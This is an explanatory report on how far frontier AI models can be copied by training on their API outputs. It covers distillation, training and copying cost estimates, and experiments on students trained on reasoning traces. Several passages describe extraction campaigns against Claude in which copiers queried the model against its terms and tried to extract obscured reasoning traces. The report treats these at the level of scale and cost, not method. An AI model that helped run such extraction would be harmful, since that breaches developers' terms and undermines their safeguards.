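# Can frontier AI models be copied cheaply through their APIs? Costs, legal protection, and incentives for secrecy and safety

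## What a frontier model consists of, and three ways to copy it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build such models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and several Chinese companies are some months behind. The models are very expensive to develop, and developers recover the cost largely by selling access. Any customer, including a rival, can therefore buy a model's answers in bulk and use them to train another model. Developers' incentives to invest, keep secrets and spend on safety depend partly on how much ability a rival can gain this way and how the cost compares with building a model from scratch.

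### From data to a paid service

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published an unusually full account of how it made its two V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The larger, V4-Pro, went through the stages that most developers use.

A finished model consists of a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a design that specifies how to combine them with an input to produce an output. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses about 49 billion of them in each step. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Its inputs and outputs consist of tokens, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* describes as the smallest pieces of text the model handles, such as a word, a number, or a punctuation mark. V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one, adds it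 to the text, and repeats the process.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other documents. At each position in the text, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result, a base model, holds a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a dependable assistant. Training at this size can easily become unstable, as V4's did repeatedly. DeepSeek's engineers found two fixes that worked, though they say they don't fully understand why. The answers a customer buys don't contain this kind of know-how.

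Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The computation is much the same, but the text now consists of good answers, such as worked solutions, finished programs and correct replies. DeepSeek did this separately for mathematics, coding and other fields, producing a specialist model for each. Human experts or another company's model can write the examples, and copying through an API depends on the computation being the same either way.

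In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives problems without answers and makes several attempts at each. A program checks whether, for example, the code passes its tests or the final number is right, and training raises the probability of the attempts that did better than the others. For tasks with no simple check, DeepSeek had the model itself grade attempts against a rubric. Attempts that involve running code need sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and a single DeepSeek cluster manages hundreds of thousands of them at once. Other developers follow a similar order. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), both on smaller models, describe pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus a stage in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

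The developer then puts the finished model on its servers and gives customers query access, usually through an application programming interface (API). Customers' software sends a prompt and receives the output, while the weights stay on the servers. DeepSeek charges $1.98 to $3.96 per million tokens of V4-Pro's output, depending on the hour. It also lets anyone download V4's weights, which makes V4 an open-weight model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of their best models, so outsiders have only query access.

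### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Averaging the predictions of many models improves accuracy but costs too much to run for large numbers of users, so they wanted one small, cheaper model that behaved like the whole group.

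"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" points out that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may be almost certain that a photograph shows a BMW, yet still give "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. Those ratios reflect which things the model treats as similar. A student model trained to match all the probabilities, which the paper calls soft targets, learns much more from each photograph than one trained only on the label "BMW".

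The mathematics is short. The network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each option $i$, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose BMW, garbage truck and carrot have invented scores of 10, 3 and −2. At $T=1$ the two wrong options get probabilities of about 0.09% and 0.0006%, which are too small to affect training much. At $T=5$ they get about 18% and 7%, and the student can learn from the difference. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both teacher and student during training, then returned it to 1 afterwards.

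On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, it made only 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against that digit, though they tuned the correction on the test itself. The smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to 3 on images of other digits.

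A language model faces the same kind of choice at every token, with the whole vocabulary as its options. Logit distillation, the older form of the method, has the student match the teacher's probabilities for all of them. Developers still use it on their own models. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist teachers for V4 and then merged their abilities into one student. The student wrote its own text, and at each token the training pulled its probabilities towards the teachers' by minimising

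$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$, $w_i$ is the importance of that teacher, and $D_{KL}$ measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and equals zero when they agree. A cheaper variant estimates the gap from the one token the student happened to write. DeepSeek found that variant noisy and often unstable, and used the full vocabulary. It could do so because it held the teachers' weights.

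Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article by a researcher who also builds open models, explains that APIs do not give customers the information the 2015 method requires. Most people now use "distillation" to mean a simpler method, in which a weaker model is trained to predict text collected from a stronger one. This is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by the stronger model. At each position, the weaker model gets only the token that the stronger model produced, without the probabilities of the alternatives.

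The text can be a plain answer or a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many models write before answering. Copiers value these traces because they show the method as well as the result. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that companies usually obscure the traces and that copiers try to extract them anyway. Copiers also ask the teacher to criticise another model's reasoning, or to grade its work and explain the grade. They can also use the grades in reinforcement learning, in place of a check.

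Much distillation is ordinary and authorised. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who leads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, adds that academics routinely distil commercial models for research, and that the field largely accepts this if they are not building a commercial competitor. The dispute is over extraction campaigns, which are organised, large-scale efforts to query a provider's model, against its terms, to gather training data for a rival. Training on American models' outputs is current practice in China, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

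### Three routes to a rival's abilities

Stealing the weights gives the thief the whole model at once. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to steal. The thief avoids the research team, the months of work and the cost of training, and can modify the model or build on it, but still has to supply the computers to run it. Building the next generation is harder, because the weights don't include the training data or methods, and the stolen model will become outdated as the original developer makes better ones. Data and methods can be stolen separately. A valuable method may fit into a sentence or two, which an employee can take to a new job or a hacker can find in internal messages, as one did at OpenAI in 2023.

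A copier that trains on a model's outputs needs accounts but doesn't have to break in. It gets examples of the abilities it chose to query, and must supply a base model, computing power and the rest of the training process itself. Toner judges that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of a developer's work but cannot copy an entire model. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says the result depends on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has. The copier also has to do research, because text from a particular teacher model can unexpectedly make the student model worse, as Interconnects reports happened in many cases.

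Reinforcement learning limits this route further. It makes the student's own successful attempts more probable, so the student has to generate those attempts itself, and text from another model cannot replace them. Interconnects identifies this generation as most of the computing cost. How much this limit protects a developer depends on how much of the benefit a student can gain by imitating a teacher that has already been trained this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial to what Chinese developers achieve after pre-training, and Toner considers the public evidence too thin to tell how large its role is. Both Anthropic and Interconnects have a stake in the question, since Anthropic sells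 the product at issue and Interconnects is written by someone who relies on model-written data to build open models.

A company that rebuilds a frontier model independently starts from published ideas and open-weight models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability and cyber security, describes one large open-weight model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced it in July 2026 for full release that month. A company that builds on K3 would still start behind the best closed models, which completed a test requiring a long chain of hacking steps in six or seven of ten tries, while K3 completed it in one of ten.

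Weights also reveal little about how to make better ones. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* notes that most open-weight releases leave the pre-training data and the complete recipe undisclosed or only partly documented. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about pre-training, sorted its sample into 27 open-weight releases and 14 that outsiders could substantially reproduce. Some reproducible releases are very complete. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, provides the weights of six models along with intermediate versions from every training stage, logs, data and code. But *Apertus 1.5*, itself a fully open release, reports that such models are increasingly rare and still less capable than open-weight ones. The most complete instructions are therefore for weaker models, and anyone trying to rebuild a frontier model has to supply the missing data, the unpublished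 methods and the computing power.

A company can easily combine these routes by starting with an open-weight base, applying published methods and adding text from a rival's API. Even *K2-Horizon*, which is fully documented, used about 10 trillion tokens of model-written (synthetic) text in pre-training. The fact that a company has caught up does not show which routes it used.

### The economic problem and the evidence on it

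A model's development cost is everything its developer spends to produce it: experiments, failed runs, data and staff as well as the final training run. The developer spends most of this before the first sale, and the amount doesn't depend on how many customers the model then attracts. Once someone has shown that a method works, or once good answers exist as text, others can build on them without paying to repeat the search. The developer therefore has to earn its money back during its lead time, the period in which it sells an ability that no rival can yet match. Lead time depends on the capability lag, the time a rival's model takes to reach the same level. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that its model trails the best closed models by roughly three to six months on standard reasoning benchmarks. If copying through an API is cheap and shortens that lag, developers have less time to recover their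 costs and less reason to invest.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether frontier models can be copied cheaply through their APIs. Cost accounts compare the price of building a model with the price of querying one, although companies choose what to count. Controlled experiments can isolate what a student model gains from a teacher, because researchers hold everything else fixed, but most involve models far smaller than those at the frontier. Theorems establish what an outsider could or could not recover through an API under stated assumptions. Reports of extraction campaigns come largely from the companies whose models the copiers queried, and they can document the scale of the querying much better than its benefit to the copier. Market data measure the capability lag but don't separate the effects of the three copying routes. Legal sources establish what a developer can forbid and enforce.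 Economic models predict how a given lag would affect investment, secrecy and safety spending, provided their assumptions hold.

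## What it costs to build a frontier model and what it costs to copy one

Published figures for the cost of a leading AI model range from a few million dollars to tens of billions, mostly because they cover different things. The narrowest cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, while the widest cover all of development. The cost of copying a model can also be counted narrowly, as the cost of the queries alone, or widely, to include everything else a copier needs to turn the answers into a usable model.

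### The final training run

Developers measure training in operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. Kaplan attributes the low count to rapid progress in algorithms, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) explains. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and the other stages after pre-training, as backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

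To turn operations into money, one needs a chip, a speed and a rental price. Nvidia's H100, a common choice for such sums, can perform about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in a number format widely used for training. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 70 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

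A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish in about 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $140 million.

Two dollars an hour is now too low a price for renting an H100. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals was at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the run would cost $190 million to $250 million. Newer chips don't obviously make the run cheaper. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, but it rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, doing the arithmetic an H100 does in an hour costs about $4.20 on a B200.

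Anthropic itself could have paid a quite different amount. It leases all of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 200,000 chips, for about $1.25 billion a month, according to Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*. That is up to $8.60 per chip-hour. At that rate, 70 million chip-hours would cost $600 million. Buyers who commit for several years pay much less.

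Kaplan's ceiling covers most, but not necessarily all, of the year's Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's strongest series, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded it without contradicting Kaplan's statement. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Fable 5.0 used $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and that the next model, whose pre-training Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will use $1.5 \times 10^{27}$.

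| Training run | Operations | At $2 an hour | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for most 2026 Claude models | $10^{26}$ | $140 million | $190 million | $250 million |
| Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0 | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | $420 million | $580 million | $740 million |
| Nesov's guess for the next model | $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ | $2.1 billion | $2.9 billion | $3.7 billion |

### From the final run to development cost

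AI companies use most of the computing they pay for on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending and computing power. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so researchers have to keep testing as they scale up. Companies that follow the frontier have to do this too, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less computing power than the American leaders, also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

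Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale give an idea of the total. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). It spent another $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of that quarter's revenue (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026). About $5 billion of the third-quarter spending was for short-term capacity, at prices well above those in multi-year contracts. The company made an operating loss that quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

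The nine months add up to $18.8 billion, enough for about a hundred runs of $10^{26}$ operations at $2.74 an hour. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023. According to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, its computing bill is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Much of the $18.8 billion paid for answering customers' queries, so the total overstates the computing cost of development. It also leaves out salaries, and Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. Anthropic spent $4.7 billion on computing for development in nine months if a quarter of the total went to it, or $9.4 billion if half did. That money covered several models that share most of their underlying research, so the cost of any single model depends partly on how the shared costs are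 divided. For one generation of models, $5 billion seems a fair working estimate, though $2 billion or $10 billion would be defensible.

### The price of the queries

The campaigns against Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 are a real case whose cost can be estimated. Interconnects estimates that the two largest collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. Anthropic counted about 16.4 million exchanges in those two campaigns, and the estimate assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That assumption is a guess, and the total changes in proportion to it.

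The bill for $N$ exchanges of $L$ tokens each is

$$C_{\text{query}} = N \times L \times \left[\, s \, p_{\text{out}} + (1-s) \, p_{\text{in}} \right] \times (1-d)$$

where $s$ is the share of tokens that the model wrote, $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are the prices of output and input tokens, and $d$ is any discount. The simplest version treats every token as output at a list price of $15 to $25 per million, with no discount. Then 150 billion tokens at $15 cost $2.25 million, and 400 billion at $25 cost $10 million.

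The copiers may well have paid less. The campaigns largely targeted coding and tool use, where the model rereads files and its own earlier steps at every turn, so input can easily make up most of the tokens. If only a fifth of the tokens were output, and input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, the bill would fall to between $0.8 million and $3.6 million. Interconnects also notes that Anthropic didn't confirm whether the copiers used the API, the chat app or its coding tool. If they used a flat-rate subscription, their bill wouldn't have depended on the token count.

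Waste, however, raises the cost. A copier that discards three in four answers has to buy four times as many tokens to end up with 150 to 400 billion good ones.

| Assumptions | 150 billion tokens at the lower price | 400 billion tokens at the higher price |
|---|---|---|
| All output, list price | $2.25 million | $10 million |
| One-fifth output, input at a fifth of the price | $0.8 million | $3.6 million |
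| The same, with a 50% discount | $0.4 million | $1.8 million |
| All output, list price, one answer in four kept | $9 million | $40 million |

Even the worst case costs less than 1% of a $5 billion development programme, and many useful datasets are far smaller. Around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, according to Epoch AI. That much text would cost $60,000 to $100,000 at Claude's prices. Olmo 3, a fully open model, was fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens, which would cost $300,000 to $500,000 to buy as output at the same prices. Using an open-weight model as the teacher would reduce the cost further. At DeepSeek's prices for V4-Pro, the full 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $0.3 million to $1.6 million.

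Training a student model on the answers costs less than buying them. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so one pass through 400 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations for a student with V4-Pro's 49 billion active weights. That is about 82,000 H100-hours, or $225,000 at October's rental price, compared with up to $10 million for the text.

API queries also appeal to companies short of chips. Customers pay as they go, without the very large upfront financial commitment that a research cluster requires. According to Interconnects, distillation is a shortcut to more computing power, and Chinese developers with more money than chips find it far easier to get access to a banned API than to smuggle in tens of thousands of processors.

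### What the queries leave out

A copier that has bought its dataset still lacks most of what it needs. Its full cost is a sum:

$$C_{\text{copy}} = C_{\text{query}} + C_{\text{base}} + C_{\text{tasks}} + C_{\text{filter}} + C_{\text{RL}} + C_{\text{staff}} + C_{\text{serve}}$$

A copier can get the base model, $C_{\text{base}}$, for free by downloading one such as V4-Pro. By the six-operations rule, V4-Pro's pre-training on 33 trillion tokens took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which would cost about $19 million in rented H100s under the same assumptions as for Claude. A copier that wants a better base than the available open-weight models has to pay for its own pre-training run and the experiments leading up to it.

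Prompts and task environments, $C_{\text{tasks}}$, vary enormously in price. A mathematics problem with a known answer costs almost nothing. A realistic software project with files, tools and reliable tests takes engineers' time to build, and a copier that wants its model to handle long tasks needs a great many such projects.

The filtering cost, $C_{\text{filter}}$, covers selecting and cleaning the answers. A developer may have a model write many tokens to check and rewrite existing text, then keep only the few good ones. According to Interconnects, the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU-hours to make synthetic data, partly on a government supercomputer and partly with donated cloud credits. A million GPU-hours would cost $2.7 million at October's H100 price.

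Reinforcement learning, $C_{\text{RL}}$, can account for a large part of a model's ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later training stages, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic ran these tests with differing settings, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain. Still, a rival that matched only the base model would have been well short of the finished product. A copier needs its own chips for reinforcement learning.

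Staff ($C_{\text{staff}}$) cost less in China. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns $100,000 to $200,000 a year, about half the American level after adjusting for the cost of living.

The serving cost, $C_{\text{serve}}$, is the cost of running the model for customers. According to Matsuoka, one copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion weights, needs around ten H100s. That comes to about $240,000 a year at October's price. The cost per answer depends heavily on how busy the machines are, and Matsuoka cites a range of $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens on identical hardware. The original developer also pays for serving, so a comparison of development costs can leave it out.

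### Three copiers

How these items add up depends on what the copier is trying to make. Take an academic group that wants one narrow skill, a start-up that wants a good commercial product in a few fields, and a laboratory that wants to keep close to the frontier across the board. Illustrative budgets, in millions of dollars and without serving, might look like this:

| Item | Academic group | Start-up | Laboratory |
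|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.08 | 1 | 10 |
| Base model, final run | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Prompts and task environments | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Computing for filtering, reinforcement learning and experiments | 0.02 | 6 | 200 |
| Staff | 0.1 | 7 | 45 |
| **Total** | **0.2** | **16** | **295** |
| **$5 billion divided by the total** | **25,000** | **about 310** | **about 17** |

The academic group buys 4 billion tokens at $20 per million, uses public problems as prompts, and does no reinforcement learning. Training a student model with 32 billion weights on that text once takes about 540 H100-hours, or $1,500, so $20,000 covers about a dozen attempts. The start-up downloads its base model, buys 50 billion tokens, rents 2.2 million H100-hours, and employs 20 people at $350,000 each. The laboratory buys 400 billion tokens at the top price, pre-trains a base model the size of V4-Pro, and employs 300 people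 at $150,000 each. Its largest expense is filtering, reinforcement learning and experiments, which together are assumed to cost ten times as much as the pre-training run.

That last assumption is the weakest, but actual company spending gives some support for a total in the hundreds of millions. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. If development budgets differ by a similar ratio, those of MiniMax and Zhipu average less than a twentieth of Anthropic's.

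Changing the $5 billion estimate for the original developer changes all three ratios by the same proportion, so the academic group's ratio remains far larger than the laboratory's. At $2 billion the ratios are 10,000, 125 and 7, and at $10 billion they are 50,000, 625 and 34. The academic group's ratio of 25,000 compares the cost of a complete frontier model with the cost of adding one skill to somebody else's model. The laboratory comes nearest to making the same product as the original developer, but it has to spend about a seventeenth as much and probably still ends up behind.

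The budgets also suggest that higher API prices would deter the wrong people, affecting academics more than well-funded companies. A tenfold rise would increase the academic group's total from $0.2 million to about $0.9 million. The laboratory's total would rise from $295 million to $385 million, which a company with serious ambitions could probably afford.

The three ratios don't measure the savings from querying alone, because a follower also benefits from open-weight models and other people's published research. For the start-up, the free open-weight model matters more than the cheap API answers. Without a suitable open-weight model, it would have to spend $19 million on a pre-training run and perhaps five times that on experiments. Its total cost would rise to about $130 million, and the ratio would fall from about 310 to under 40, even though the queries would still cost $1 million.

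Followers also save by waiting. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training computation. In an older example from Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months despite limited public information. The followers didn't need to buy the original model's answers in bulk in either case.

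A fairer measure of the queries' value is how much more the laboratory would have to spend without them. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can cut the computing needed for broad abilities several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. If the saving were threefold and applied to all of the laboratory's computing, the laboratory would need $660 million of computing without the queries instead of $220 million, so $10 million of answers would save it $440 million. If the queries saved only a tenth of what it would otherwise spend on computing, they would save about $24 million. They would still be worth buying, but would hardly explain how the laboratory keeps up.

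### Why the famous low figures mislead

The best-known number in the debate is $5.6 million, the training cost that DeepSeek gave for its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. There is no particular reason to doubt the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. H100s running at 40% of their full speed would need 2.8 million hours for that, almost exactly the number DeepSeek reported.

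The $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also left out salaries and priced the chips as rentals, although DeepSeek had to have a cluster available. Comparing $5.6 million with a $5 billion development programme gives a ratio of about 900, but most of that gap comes from comparing one company's final run with another company's entire research effort.

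Final training runs make a better comparison. Kaplan's ceiling of $10^{26}$ operations is 25 times the estimate for R1, and the Claude models in question came out a year or more after R1. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 rivalled, took $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, ten times as many as R1. A tenfold difference is impressive, and better methods may explain much of it, but Epoch AI considers many of the claims about R1's cheapness overstated.

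Fine-tuning budgets can mislead in a similar way, because they leave out the base model. If someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on a teacher's answers in 622 GPU-hours and compares this with 1.2 million hours for training a model in full, the ratio is about 1,900. The 622 hours are plausible, since one pass through 4 billion tokens takes a 32-billion-weight student about 540. But pre-training the base model can take millions of hours. On the same assumptions as before, V4-Pro's pre-training would have taken about 6.8 million H100-hours. The 622 hours are an accurate count of what the copier used, but they are a guide to the computation needed to make a capable model only as long as someone else keeps giving away the base model.

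### A gap of several thousand times by 2030?

Matsuoka, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, projects that the gap between the cost of building a frontier model and the cost of copying one will become far wider. In this scenario, a frontier training run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. Over the same period, the cost of reproducing the previous frontier's abilities, through distillation and reinforcement learning on an open-weight base, falls towards $5 million. The ratio of training cost to copying cost rises from about 40 to between 3,600 and 7,400.

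The projection rests on a few growth rates. Computing per frontier run grows 2.5-fold a year, while the hardware cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% if the current shortage of memory chips lasts. Over four years that gives

$$1.5 \times (2.5 \times 0.75)^4 \approx 18.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.5 \times (2.5 \times 0.9)^4 \approx 38.4$$

in billions of dollars. Today's ratio of 40 implies a copying cost of about $37 million, so reaching $5 million means a fall of roughly 40% every year. Matsuoka attributes the fall to better recipes and to each newly released open-weight base.

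Small changes compound over four years, and the result is very sensitive to them:

| Change to the scenario | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 3,600 to 7,400 |
| Computing per run doubles each year instead of growing 2.5-fold | 1,500 to 3,100 |
| A frontier run costs $250 million in 2026 instead of $1.5 billion | 620 to 1,280 |
| Copying stays at about $37 million | 490 to 1,030 |
| The frontier run starts at $250 million and copying stays at $37 million | 80 to 170 |

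The starting cost of $1.5 billion looks high for a typical model after Kaplan's disclosure, which came five months after Matsuoka's paper. At October's rental price, that sum buys nearly $8 \times 10^{26}$ operations, eight times the ceiling for most of the year's Claude models. It looks more reasonable for the very largest runs, since Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next model implies about twice as much. The growth rate is also uncertain. If better algorithms account for most of the progress, as Kaplan argues, developers may be able to stay at the frontier without raising the computing in each run 2.5-fold every year. They may equally decide to use both better algorithms and more computing.

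Hardware prices could make frontier models more expensive to train than in the scenario. If the cost per operation didn't fall at all, a frontier training run in 2030 would cost $59 billion. Copiers rent the same chips, though, so their costs would probably stop falling too.

The projected $5 million for copying depends on companies continuing to release strong base models. Epoch AI points out how often they change their release policies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, championed open release in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep the weights of its next generation of models closed, at least at first. Alibaba had also shown signs of moving toward closed models, while Baidu had moved toward open ones after DeepSeek's success. A copier who had to pre-train a base model to 2030 standards would need far more than $5 million.

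The two costs in the ratio are also for different products. Matsuoka's expensive run produces the newest frontier model, while the cheap copy reaches only the previous frontier, which, according to the paper, is good enough for most customers. A ratio of several thousand would therefore indicate how cheaply others can make last year's product. The laboratory's budget is a better guide to what a rival would have to spend to make this year's.

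Developers also have to be able to finance frontier training runs. A single run at $18 billion to $38 billion would consume between half and nearly all of what Anthropic spends on computing in a year, at its third-quarter rate. Matsuoka expects developers to recover such sums from the minority of customers who need frontier ability, and sees a 25% chance of a crash in which AI becomes a cheap commodity. If cheap copies draw away enough of those customers, developers won't pay for runs of that size, and the gap will stop growing well short of several thousand.

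## What experiments show about learning from another model's outputs

The cost of querying a model is fairly easy to estimate, but the value of its answers to a copier depends on how much a student model learns from them. Researchers can measure this in smaller models by training copies of the same base model in different ways and giving them all the same tests.

### Imitation before reasoning traces

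In early 2023 several teams fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the results came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

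The student models did much worse on tests with known answers. Training on the broad mix of conversations made them less accurate than their base models on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. ChatGPT scored 31 on the same test.

| Training | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no imitation | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow set of factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

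The students had learned ChatGPT's style. After training on 150 million tokens, a student used a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, compared with 13% for the base model. When ChatGPT answered the same questions a second time, it used a list in only 83% of those cases. The students also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, and raters without expert knowledge could easily miss their errors.

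The narrow dataset, only about 6,000 questions and answers written by ChatGPT in the style of the test, worked far better. It closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger base model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data. But someone copying a model today can download a far better base model than any available in 2023, and the student models in this study learned only from finished answers, without the reasoning behind them.

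### What reasoning traces changed

A student model trains on every token of a reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of tokens for a mathematics problem whose answer may be a single number. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers could train small models on the traces of DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini once those traces became visible.

In the best-known test, DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on 800,000 examples generated with R1 and used no reinforcement learning afterwards (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Four of the fine-tuned models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, show how the results vary with size. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH-500 has easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

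| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

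Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, at mathematics. But some abilities decline much faster than others as students get smaller. The smallest student reaches 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, 36% on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. It scores 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%. After subtracting those 25 points from every model's score, the largest of these students reaches about 80% of R1's score and the smallest reaches 19%. A small model can apparently learn routines for standard problems from traces, but hard science questions also require knowledge, and 1.5 billion weights probably can't hold enough of it.

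These students differ in more than size. The two smallest started from base models specialised in mathematics, which probably raised their scores on AIME and MATH-500. A student built on Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-weight Qwen student. That Qwen student needs about a twentieth of R1's memory but nearly as much computation per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

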